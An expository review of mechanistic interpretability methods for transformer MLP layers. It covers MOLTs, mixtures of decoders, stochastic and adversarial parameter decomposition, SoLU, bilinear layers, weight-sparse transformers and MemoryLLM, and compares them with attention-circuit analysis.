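One matrix for the relation "capital of" could turn France into Paris and Japan into Tokyo, but this can leave just as much to explain, even though it shortens the list of units. If 50 countries have perpendicular directions and so do their capitals, an exact matrix needs a rank of 50, which gives it as many read and write directions as 50 transcoder features. Transforms simplify the explanation most when the outputs follow a pattern, as in a rotation, and least when the model has memorised unrelated pairs.

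### Accuracy at the same number of active units

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same L0, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the layer more accurately than transcoders that took 1,024 times as much compute to train. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features, and by that size adding more barely helped, though Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning could explain this.

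In another model, with 18 layers, the MOLTs' Jacobians also matched the MLP's substantially better than the transcoders' did. The transcoders' match worsened with size, while the MOLTs' match was more stable.

Comparing at equal L0 favors MOLTs, however. Their transforms had ranks from 32 to 512, and even a rank-32 transform has about as many parameters as 32 transcoder features. Ten active transforms can therefore respond to changes in at least 320 directions, compared with ten for ten active transcoder features. Some of the better match must come from this extra capacity. The results show that MOLTs imitate an MLP efficiently, but not that they give a shorter explanation of what it does on a particular input.

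The gates were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. For example, one high-rank transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. The matrices were harder to interpret. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after the layer, then looked for pairs of features that a transform connected strongly. Most of these connections made little sense, probably because of interference.

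Attribution graphs reduced this problem, as they had for transcoders, but many connections passed through transforms for common words such as "is". In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which repeats the input and doesn't show how the two are related. A MOLT does specify the operation, in which the gate reads one feature and the matrix transforms another, but it is difficult to find which features those are.

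### Scaling a shared output

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar layer, the Mixture of Decoders (MxD), at about the same time. It starts with a full set of hidden neurons z = f(Ex), as many as in the original MLP, and applies a few active matrices, called experts, to them:

MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n W_n z

Here a_n is the strength of expert n after a TopK step. For GPT-2, separate matrices for all 21,490 experts would take about 51 billion parameters. The experts therefore share one matrix D, and each has only a vector c_n of its own:

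W_n = diag(c_n) D

The diagonal matrix diag(c_n) multiplies each coordinate of the output by a number. This reduces the total to about 19 million parameters, not counting those that compute z and the strengths. If no entry of c_n is zero, W_n has the same rank as D, so an expert can be a full-rank map, unlike a MOLT transform. The whole layer simplifies to

MxD(x) = (Σ_n a_n c_n) ⊙ (Dz)

For example, if Dz is (3, 2) and the active experts' vectors add up to (2, −1), the output is (6, −2).

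Oldfield and colleagues compared MxDs with transcoders and skip transcoders on GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B. At every level of sparsity they tried, replacing an MLP with an MxD raised the model's loss less than replacing it with either kind of transcoder. The MxDs' reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller, even though the skip transcoders had slightly more parameters. Individual MxD experts did about as well as transcoder features at detecting known concepts, such as the topic of a news article, and at steering generated text.

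These results provide little information about composition, because the nonlinear step takes place in z, where any number of neurons can be active. An MxD could even copy the original layer exactly by keeping one expert on at a constant strength, with every entry of its c_n equal to 1, and reusing the MLP's own weights for E and D. It would then have an L0 of 1 and no error without explaining anything about the layer. The trained MxDs did develop a shared expert for a common base transformation, although Oldfield and colleagues could train them without one with a small loss of accuracy.

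The experts are full rank, but their flexibility is also limited because they differ only in how they scale the residual stream's coordinates, which have little meaning individually. No expert can rotate the shared output by 36 degrees, for example, as a MOLT transform could.

### Dividing the model's own weights

MOLTs and MxDs are still substitutes for the MLP, and they may compute its output in a different way. Parameter decomposition instead writes the model's weights as a sum of parts and looks for parts that the model uses separately. In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each part covered the whole network. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), an interview, one of its developers discusses the three criteria behind it:

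- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: each input needs as few parts as possible.
- Simplicity: each part does as little as possible.

APD was impractical for larger networks. Every part took as much memory as the entire model, and the results depended heavily on the training settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper method, SPD, which divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

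W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads along v_c and writes along u_c, so it contributes (v_c · x)u_c to the output. In an MLP, a subcomponent of W_in reads a direction in the residual stream and can write to many neurons. A subcomponent of W_out reads a pattern across many neurons and writes a direction to the stream. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that SPD recovered known mechanisms in toy models better than APD did.

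A matrix has many such decompositions, just as 5 can be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. To choose between them, the method uses a separate network to predict how much the model needs each subcomponent on each input. This causal importance, g_c, ranges from 0 to 1. A subcomponent has to stay if its importance is 1, but if it is 0, researchers should be able to remove any fraction of the subcomponent without changing the model's predictions. Training penalises the total importance, so that the model needs few subcomponents on each input.

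### Why every combination matters

It isn't enough for the model to work when all the unimportant parts are gone. Imagine a layer with a single weight of 2, which someone splits into 2 + 2 − 2. They label the first part important on French text, the second important on English text, and the third never important. On French text, the possible combinations give:

| Parts left in | Weight |
|---|---|
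| First only | 2 |
| First and second | 4 |
| First and third | 0 |
| All three | 2 |

The layer has no separate weights for French and English, but a decomposition that invents them still passes when we keep only the important part, and its three parts add up to the original weight. We can find the mistake by testing the middle two rows. With enough invented parts, a decomposition could give every training example its own part. It would then memorise the data, and we would learn nothing about the model from it.

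The stricter test also determines whether explanations can be combined. If one set of parts explains the French text and another explains the English text, the two sets together should work on both. In this example, they give a weight of 4, which is wrong for both languages.

Thousands of subcomponents have too many combinations to test them all, so SPD tests random ones, but the errors from random removals can cancel out. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant parts each change an output by 1, half up and half down. Removing each part with a probability of one half typically shifts the output by about 5, but removing only the 50 that lower it raises it by 50.

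Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a search for the most damaging removals. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) because of this search. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs. Without this penalty, one subcomponent sometimes did two unrelated jobs, one when its reading was positive and the other when it was negative.

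### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, including its attention weights but not its embeddings. The model's MLPs use GELU and have no gates. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were important at each token position.

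Those 205 subcomponents don't reproduce the model fully. The original model's loss was 2.71, and it rose to 2.94 when only the important subcomponents were kept. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. With all the subcomponents kept, the loss was 2.72, so most of the gap comes from treating small contributions as unimportant.

When the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did for the same number of active units. This held for three ways of counting active units, including by number of parameters. But VPD's training objective was closer to what the test measured, because VPD learns to match the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output.

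Bushnaq and colleagues then trained transcoders on final predictions too, and VPD's lead disappeared. The new transcoders came in two main versions. In one, each layer received the original model's stream during training. In the other, it received the stream as altered by the transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows how much each method raised the loss:

| Method | Tested on the original stream | Tested on the altered stream |
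|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | As little as 0.18 | About 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on the altered stream | About 1.6–2.2 | As little as 0.32 |
| VPD | About 0.32–0.42 | About 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but did far worse under the others. They had evidently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of simply copying each MLP. VPD's performance was stable across conditions, as we would expect, because its components are pieces of the original weights and were trained with many different combinations missing. The transcoders' failure is evidence against training them on final predictions more than against transcoders in general.

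The evidence on whether VPD finds the right parts is also mixed. Making the decomposition up to eight times larger barely changed the number of subcomponents in use, while larger transcoders used nearly all their extra features. This suggests VPD doesn't keep splitting one part into narrower ones. But retraining VPD from a different random seed gave subcomponents whose closest matches in the original run had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, we should be cautious about calling any one set of subcomponents the model's mechanisms.

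### When the search for damage runs longer

VPD's central requirement is that unimportant subcomponents can go in any combination. To test it, Bushnaq and colleagues let the search for damaging removals run for longer and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

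At 160 steps, the predictions are almost unrelated to the original model's, even though the search can remove only subcomponents labelled unimportant. The decomposition therefore meets its requirement only when the search is weak.

But perfect robustness may not be the right goal. In a model with superposition, thousands of unused parts each add a little interference, and a long search can find a rare combination of parts whose interference accumulates. Bushnaq and colleagues propose testing instead whether a decomposition withstands the removals researchers would want to make in practice. This test is reasonable for editing a model, but it leaves open whether explanations of single inputs will combine into an explanation of the whole network, which was the main reason for the strict test.

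VPD is also limited because it tells parts apart by when the model uses them. A commenter in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all were active on every token.

### Rewiring and larger models

Because a subcomponent has separate read and write directions, researchers can change what it writes without changing what it responds to. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tried this on a 12-layer model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. To save compute, they decomposed only the weights that matter for two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and put the rest into one large remainder. The model completes these lines with "np" and "pd".

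Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, one pair from an attention layer and one pair from an MLP's W_out matrix. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is better evidence than accurate reconstruction, because the method doesn't train for swaps and these were the only two pairs they tried. But the completions are short and memorised, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect other knowledge to be harder to edit.

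Full decompositions may not extend easily to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to single matrices in three models. They then gave a language model five texts, four that activated one subcomponent and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Accuracy on VPD's subcomponents was 37% for a W_in matrix from GPT-2, 20% for a W_out matrix from Gemma 2 2B and 22% for an attention matrix from Qwen 3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing.

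Cao and colleagues' method, ASPD, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It ties each subcomponent to a feature in the stream, so the subcomponent is active exactly when the feature is, and it trains on the matrix's output instead of the model's final predictions. The comparison comes from ASPD's developers, and VPD's settings need careful tuning for each model. Still, VPD's near-random scores on two models suggest that its interpretable parts don't automatically carry over to larger models.

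ASPD also connects the two approaches. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, in which the direction that determines when a part is active is also the direction it reads. When the two directions differ, as they can in a gated neuron or a MOLT transform, one feature can control what the part does to another.

### What happens inside the nonlinearity

Parameter decomposition splits W_in and W_out, but the nonlinearity between them creates the new features. Suppose two subcomponents of W_in carry features a and b, respectively, to the same neuron. Depending on its bias, the neuron may compute an AND or a rough OR. With either function, when both features are on, removing either subcomponent changes the output, and the output rises one for one with each feature. A list of important subcomponents for such an input therefore doesn't show which function the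 neuron computes.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this. Their attribution graphs measure how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but such a graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output. The network that predicts causal importance is a transformer that reads activations from the whole model, including later layers. It doesn't supply the missing rule either, because it can label a subcomponent important without showing what in the MLP's input made it so.

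In an appendix, they take a first step towards describing the interactions. For two subcomponents c and d of W_in, they multiply two kinds of overlap:

I_cd = (Σ_i |u_ic| |u_id| / Σ_i u_ic²) × (Σ |s_c| |s_d| / Σ s_c²)

Here u_ic is the weight with which c writes to neuron i, and s_c is c's activation multiplied by its causal importance. The second pair of sums runs over many tokens. The first factor is large if c and d write to the same neurons, and the second is large if they are active at the same time. Each subcomponent has a score of 1 with itself. If c writes equally to four neurons, d writes with the same weight to just one of them, and d is active on half the tokens where c is active, at equal strengths, then I_cd is 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8.

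In the model's first MLP layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that the researchers had already grouped together because the model tends to use them at the same time. Others came from a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. It is encouraging that most interactions were weak, because small groups are much easier to study than thousands of parts that all affect each other. It also makes sense in theory, since unrelated circuits that interacted in the same neurons would interfere with each other. The second layer had many more interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may mean that VPD decomposed it badly.

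But two subcomponents can have a high score without forming a new feature. If the neuron in the example had a bias of 5, it would always stay above its threshold and output a + b + 5. It would only add the two features, yet the score would be the same as for the AND neuron. The score also doesn't depend on whether the subcomponents push a neuron in the same direction or in opposite ones, or on whether the neuron affects the model's predictions.

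VPD therefore narrows the search for composition, but does not complete it, by identifying read directions in W_in, write directions in W_out and pairs of subcomponents that might combine in the neurons between the two matrices. A next step would be to switch the members of one small group of subcomponents on and off in every combination. Measuring the non-linear excess, as in the study of athletes' names, could then show whether the neurons add their inputs or compute a conjunction.

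## Architectures whose MLPs are easier to read

Weight decomposition leaves the nonlinearity in the middle of the MLP unexplained. Another approach is to train a model whose MLP layers have a simpler nonlinearity or far fewer connections. If the model performs as well as an ordinary one, developers could use it instead. If not, it may still show what to look for in ordinary models, provided both learn similar mechanisms.

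### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make more neurons represent a single feature. They replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z)

where z lists the values of all the layer's neurons before activation. With four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron passes almost unchanged. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but it shrinks to a quarter of its size, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Spreading a feature over several neurons therefore weakens it.

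By itself, this change made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Following SoLU with LayerNorm, which rescales the activations to a standard size, restored normal performance in models with up to 50 billion parameters.

The researchers then looked at the texts that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

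But LayerNorm partly reverses the suppression. It ignores the overall size of its input, so the denominator of the softmax cancels out:

LayerNorm(z ⊙ softmax(z)) = LayerNorm(z ⊙ e^z)

A feature spread over several neurons can therefore survive as small activations, which LayerNorm enlarges. In an informal check, one researcher sorted about a thousand texts for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Unrelated texts were much more common among its weak activations after LayerNorm than before. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because it covers only strong activations.

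The clearer neurons in SoLU models suggested what MLPs build at different depths, though SoLU doesn't show how a neuron combines its inputs. Some early neurons joined pieces of words, such as "Trend" and "ing". A middle-layer neuron responded to a number only when it was a count of people. Late neurons turned words back into tokens, for example by favouring "rag" after "st" to spell "stragglers". Ordinary models also detect word pairs in their early layers, though usually with groups of neurons.

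### Bilinear layers and their interaction matrices

An ordinary gated neuron roughly multiplies its two readings when its gate is open. A bilinear layer makes the product exact by leaving out SiLU:

Bilinear(x) = W_down ((W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to read from the weights which pairs of features such a layer combines. Choose an output direction d, such as the direction of a feature that a later layer reads. With g_j, u_j and w_j as the gate, up and write directions of neuron j, the layer's output along d is

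d · Bilinear(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = ½ Σ_j (d · w_j)(g_j u_jᵀ + u_j g_jᵀ)

Q is the interaction matrix. If two input features have directions p and q and strengths a and b, their joint contribution to the output is 2ab(pᵀQq). The factor pᵀQq depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Q also sums the contributions of all the neurons, so this factor doesn't depend on how the computation is divided among them.

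Q can be broken down further into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions v_i with strengths λ_i:

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

For example, suppose the stream's two coordinates are features a and b, each either 0 or 1:

| Function | Output | Rows of Q | Eigenvectors and strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | (0, ½) and (½, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 with ½; (1, −1)/√2 with −½ |
| Exactly one | (a − b)² | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (1, −1)/√2 with 2; (1, 1)/√2 with 0 |

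For the AND, the two terms are (a + b)²/4 and −(a − b)²/4. If only one feature is on, they are 1/4 and −1/4, which cancel. If both are on, they are 1 and 0, which sum to 1. "Exactly one" needs only one eigenvector, because (a − b)² is 1 when either feature is on alone and 0 otherwise.

Unlike a single ReLU neuron, a bilinear layer can't compute "a AND b AND c" exactly in one step, because it would have to multiply three features together.

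### Digits, negation and the limits of pairs

Pearce and colleagues first applied the method to classifiers of handwritten digits. Each digit had 512 eigenvectors, but only a few had large strengths. Keeping just a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the top stroke and the next two the bottom part.

When the training images had no added noise, the eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. The researchers used those eigenvectors, without running the model, to design edge patterns that made it misclassify digits. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the model computes.

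One feature in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories is active on words such as "not" and favours positive words such as "good". Its interaction matrix resembled an AND between features for negation and features that favour negative words such as "bad". Each type of feature had almost no effect alone. The matrix had two dominant eigenvectors, with strengths of 0.62 and −0.66, so it worked much like the AND in the table. This is a complete account of a composition step because it identifies the input features, the operation and the output, but the researchers picked the example because it was clear.

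A broader test covered output features in models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, predictions from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's strength when it was active. This correlation doesn't show how often the eigenvectors would wrongly predict that an inactive feature was active.

The result also depended on the sparse autoencoder that supplied the output directions. Training an autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. The interaction matrix is exact for any direction, but it is informative only if the direction is a real feature.

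Larger models also have too many interactions to read one by one. With 10,000 input features, each output feature can depend on about 50 million pairs of them. Stacking layers makes this worse, because each layer can double the number of features multiplied together. Ignoring attention and rescaling, the output of 12 layers can include products of 4,096 features.

Researchers can avoid listing these products by comparing whole networks. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) define a similarity score for bilinear networks, computed from the weights alone. It equals 1 only if the two networks' outputs are proportional on every input. In one test, they trained a digit classifier to label any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary images did not reveal this change, but the score revealed it and located it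 in the output for 9. However, the score compares functions, so two networks that reach the same outputs through different intermediate steps also score 1.

### What bilinear layers cost

Bilinear layers lose little performance at the sizes tested so far. In small models, Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU, the usual gated layer, needed 6% less training data to reach the same loss, but the two were about equal when trained for the same time. *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* reports almost no difference between the two in models with about 500 million parameters. Also replacing the softmax in attention with products required about 4% more data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) is less favourable to bilinear layers and proposes a new activation function to close the performance gap while keeping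 the weights readable.

Even so, gated layers with a nonlinearity remain the default, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that no exact interaction matrix exists for them. Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, to bilinear layers, although the same paper says that obtaining such layers requires training from scratch. They replaced SiLU with z/(1 + e^(−βz)) and gradually lowered β from 1 to 0, where the function becomes z/2. After 400 million tokens of training, the converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model given the same extra training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking.

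A small gap in loss doesn't show that the converted model works the same way as the original. A neuron with a gate value of −4 and an up value of −3 has an activation of 0.22 with SiLU but 6 after the conversion. Gates in ordinary models are often negative, so the extra training must change the behavior of many neurons. An interaction matrix from the converted model is therefore only a hypothesis about how the original works.

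### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary MLP, every neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which OpenAI published in November 2025, removed most of these connections. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. (The Sparse Transformer used to test transcoders instead limits how many neurons are active.)

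The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the circuit with the fewest nonzero weights that reached a target loss when everything outside it was set to its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

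The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections and includes two neurons in the first MLP layer. One produces a signal for any opening quotation mark. The other's signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head ten layers later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

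These neurons are easy to read, but they do little composition. A token can't be both a single and a double quotation mark, so adding the two token features gives an exact OR, and subtracting one from the other distinguishes the two types. Neither step needs a nonlinearity, although the neurons may help remove stray signals from other tokens.

In a second circuit, which decides whether to close a list with "]" or "]]", attention performs the nonlinear computation. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and the softmax in another head acts as a threshold on that average. This account correctly predicted two errors. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with "]]". In a very long nested list, the average fell too low, and the model wrote "]". The account is simplified and omits 48 neurons from a later MLP layer, so the role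 of MLPs in this task is less clear. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, relies mainly on two attention heads.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. For a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights have smaller circuits and make better predictions, but the researchers have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

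To connect the sparse circuits to ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These experiments suggest that the two models represent some of the same features, but not that the dense model's neurons compute them the same way.

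### Linear neurons with a sparse gate

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, introduced a layer that costs less compute instead of more. It has a very large pool of neurons and uses only a few for each token:

y = Σ_i s_i (r_i · x) w_i, summed over the selected neurons

Here r_i and w_i are the read and write directions of neuron i, and s_i is a score that a separate gating network computes from x. The layer selects the eight neurons with the highest scores and repeats this in several parallel channels. The neurons have no activation function, so once the scores are fixed, the layer is a low-rank matrix, similar to the transforms in a MOLT.

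At four compute budgets, Schug's layer had lower perplexity (e raised to the average loss) than ordinary and gated MLPs, and was competitive with mixture-of-experts layers. Adding an activation function made it worse. At the largest budget, perplexity rose from 18.2 to 20.6 with a SiLU-type function and to 21.1 with ReLU. The budgets are measured in arithmetic operations, and current hardware is much better suited to dense layers, so the advantage may not mean faster training. The budgets were also far below those of leading language models.

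The nonlinearity is now in the gate. Suppose the gate can select only one of two neurons. The first neuron's score is a + b, where a and b are features that are each 0 or 1, and the second neuron's score is always 1.5. The gate selects the first neuron only when both features are on, so the selection computes an AND. The threshold of 1.5 comes from the second neuron's score, not from the first neuron's weights, so to explain why a neuron is active, we also need to know the scores of the neurons it competes with.

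In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug found that the gates tended to select similar neurons for similar words. The closest matches for "dog" included "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse". This shows that the model reuses groups of neurons, but it doesn't show which features the gates combine to select them.

He also swapped the scores between prompts such as "The turtle was", which the model should complete with "slow", and prompts about other nouns. The swap moved the prediction partway towards the other noun's adjective, and it worked better when made at the noun than at "was". This fits the evidence from ordinary models that MLPs add facts about a subject at the subject's position.

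### MLPs that receive no context

*MemoryLLM* removes the context that makes Geva and colleagues' key-value account hard to test in ordinary models. If x_0 is the token's original embedding and x_L is the residual stream at layer L, then

x_(L+1) = x_L + Attention(x_L) + MLP_L(x_0)

Every MLP, at any depth, thus receives only the current token, so its output for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary can be computed once and stored in a table.

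Each MLP reads only the current token's embedding, so its inputs are completely clear. Tokens with related meanings, such as personal names or places, activate similar neurons. An MLP can turn the embedding of "York" into a feature for place names, but it can't combine "New" with "York" or use a feature that an earlier layer built. Any feature that depends on two tokens has to come from attention or from the rescaling of the stream.

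The researchers also halved the output of every MLP and measured the effect on different tasks. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 36% to 11%, while accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell only from 70% to 68%. They conclude that the MLPs matter more for recall than for reasoning. This division is doubtful because they count LAMBADA as recall, although it depends heavily on context. Winogrande, one of their reasoning tests, also had almost no room to fall, since it started at 52% and guessing gives 50%.

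Removing context also makes predictions worse. With 737 million parameters in total, MemoryLLM had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model. The comparison is more favorable to MemoryLLM if the stored tables don't count towards its size. That leaves 245 million parameters in active use, and it beat an ordinary model with 265 million, which had a perplexity of 23.2.

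A variant called Flex-MemoryLLM performs almost as well as an ordinary model with 1.2 billion parameters. It moves some of the MLP parameters into a module that does read the residual stream, but that module is linear, so only attention and rescaling can combine words nonlinearly. This suggests that, at this scale, a model can predict text almost as well without MLPs that combine features from different words, though ordinary models may still use theirs that way.

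## Why MLP layers are harder to interpret than attention

In their 2021 framework for transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers that had attention layers but no MLPs. They left out MLPs partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them. They called the omission a major weakness, since MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their success with attention depended on several properties of attention heads that MLP layers lack.

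### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. To update the token at position i (the query), a head first gives a score to every position j up to and including i (the keys):

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

Softmax turns these scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1. The head then outputs

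Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The matrix W_QK determines which positions an attention head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them. Researchers call these the QK and OV circuits.

The head's only nonlinear step is computing its attention pattern, the weights A_ij. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagined running a model twice, saving the patterns on the first run and reusing them on the second. With the patterns fixed, each head's output is linear in its input. In a model without MLPs, the scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens, if we ignore the rescaling of the stream. Researchers can write these scores as a sum over paths through the heads and study each path separately.

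The pattern is also easy to display, as a grid with a row for each query token and a column for each key token.

Finally, heads combine by matrix multiplication. If a second head copies what the first wrote, the two act like a single head with the pattern A₂A₁ and the copying matrix W_OV₂W_OV₁. The first head can also change where the second attends by writing something that the second head's W_QK reads.

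### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. In "Harry Potter waved and Harry", it predicts "Potter". This takes two heads in different layers. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, so the position of "Potter" now also holds the information that "Harry" came before it. The second, the induction head itself, looks for positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. Its score for position j includes the term

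x_iᵀ (W_QK W_OV′) x_(j−1)

where W_OV′ belongs to the first head. If the product of the two matrices matches each token with itself, this term is large wherever the token before position j is the same as the current one. With made-up scores of 4 for a match and 0 otherwise, the last "Harry" attends as follows:

| Key token | Token copied from the position before | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
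| Harry | None | 0 | 0.02 |
| Potter | Harry | 4 | 0.93 |
| waved | Potter | 0 | 0.02 |
| and | waved | 0 | 0.02 |
| Harry | and | 0 | 0.02 |

The head then copies "Potter" to the last position and raises its score as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also had the matching and copying structure the account predicts. After fixing a bug in their code, the researchers found that the account was slightly too simple, because two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to several recent tokens.

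### What MLPs lack

The same expansion into paths stops at an MLP's nonlinearity. Freezing which ReLU neurons are active would also make the MLP linear, but it would remove the step we most want to explain. For example, if a and b are binary, the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only when both are 1, so whether it is active is the conjunction itself. Freezing an attention head's pattern also leaves out why the head attended where it did, but we can still see what information it moved and how that information affected the output.

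Elhage and colleagues had a clear plan to read from an MLP's weights which tokens or earlier neurons excite each neuron and what that neuron writes. The plan needs neurons with recognisable meanings, but they found few. The main exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

There are also far more neurons than heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of its 32 layers) and 458,752 neurons, or 448 neurons per head. But a neuron writes in one direction, while each of these heads can write in up to 128, so the MLP layers have only 3.5 times as many write directions as the attention layers.

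MLPs have no display as informative as an attention pattern, whose axes are both labelled with words. A researcher can colour a text by a neuron's activation, but this shows only where the neuron fired, not what in its input made it fire. The number of values doesn't explain the difference. On a text of 895 tokens, one of Llama's attention layers has exactly as many attention weights as the MLP layer has activations, and on longer texts it has more.

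The important units also change more from input to input. In an MLP layer, a different subset of the 14,336 neurons can matter at every token. An attention head may attend to different words in each text, but each layer has only 32 heads to check.

### Comparing circuit sizes

MLPs got their reputation for being hard to interpret partly from how researchers measured them. Arora and colleagues found that the grammar circuits they traced were about 100 times smaller when they counted neurons instead of MLP output coordinates.

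In the same study, when the researchers chose units without contrasting sentences, neurons gave considerably smaller circuits than attention outputs and the other alternatives. We would expect the opposite if MLP computation were always more spread out than attention. But the comparison was unfair to attention in the same way that earlier ones had been unfair to MLPs, because the individual coordinates of an attention layer's output have little meaning. It also didn't measure whole heads or the reasons for their patterns.

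Parameter decomposition splits both kinds of layer by the same method, which allows a fairer comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues found 848 subcomponents in use in the second of their model's four layers, with 386 in the attention matrices and 462 in the MLP. Attention had nearly half of the subcomponents but only a third of the layer's weights. This layer had by far the fewest subcomponents in use, so it may not be typical, and the count doesn't measure how hard each subcomponent is to understand.

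### Explaining why a head attends

Attribution graphs built from transcoders freeze the attention patterns without explaining them, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it predicts "Sally", but the graph only connects the first "Sally" to the answer.

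Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by applying features to the attention scores. Suppose sparse autoencoders describe the stream at the query as Σ_s a_s d_s and at the key as Σ_t b_t d_t, where a_s and b_t are activations and the d's are feature directions. The score is then

s_ij = Σ_s Σ_t a_s b_t (d_sᵀ W_QK d_t)

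plus terms for biases and for what the autoencoders missed. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs by size. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses similar pairs to write a head's computation as weighted rules, each of which matches one feature followed later by another.

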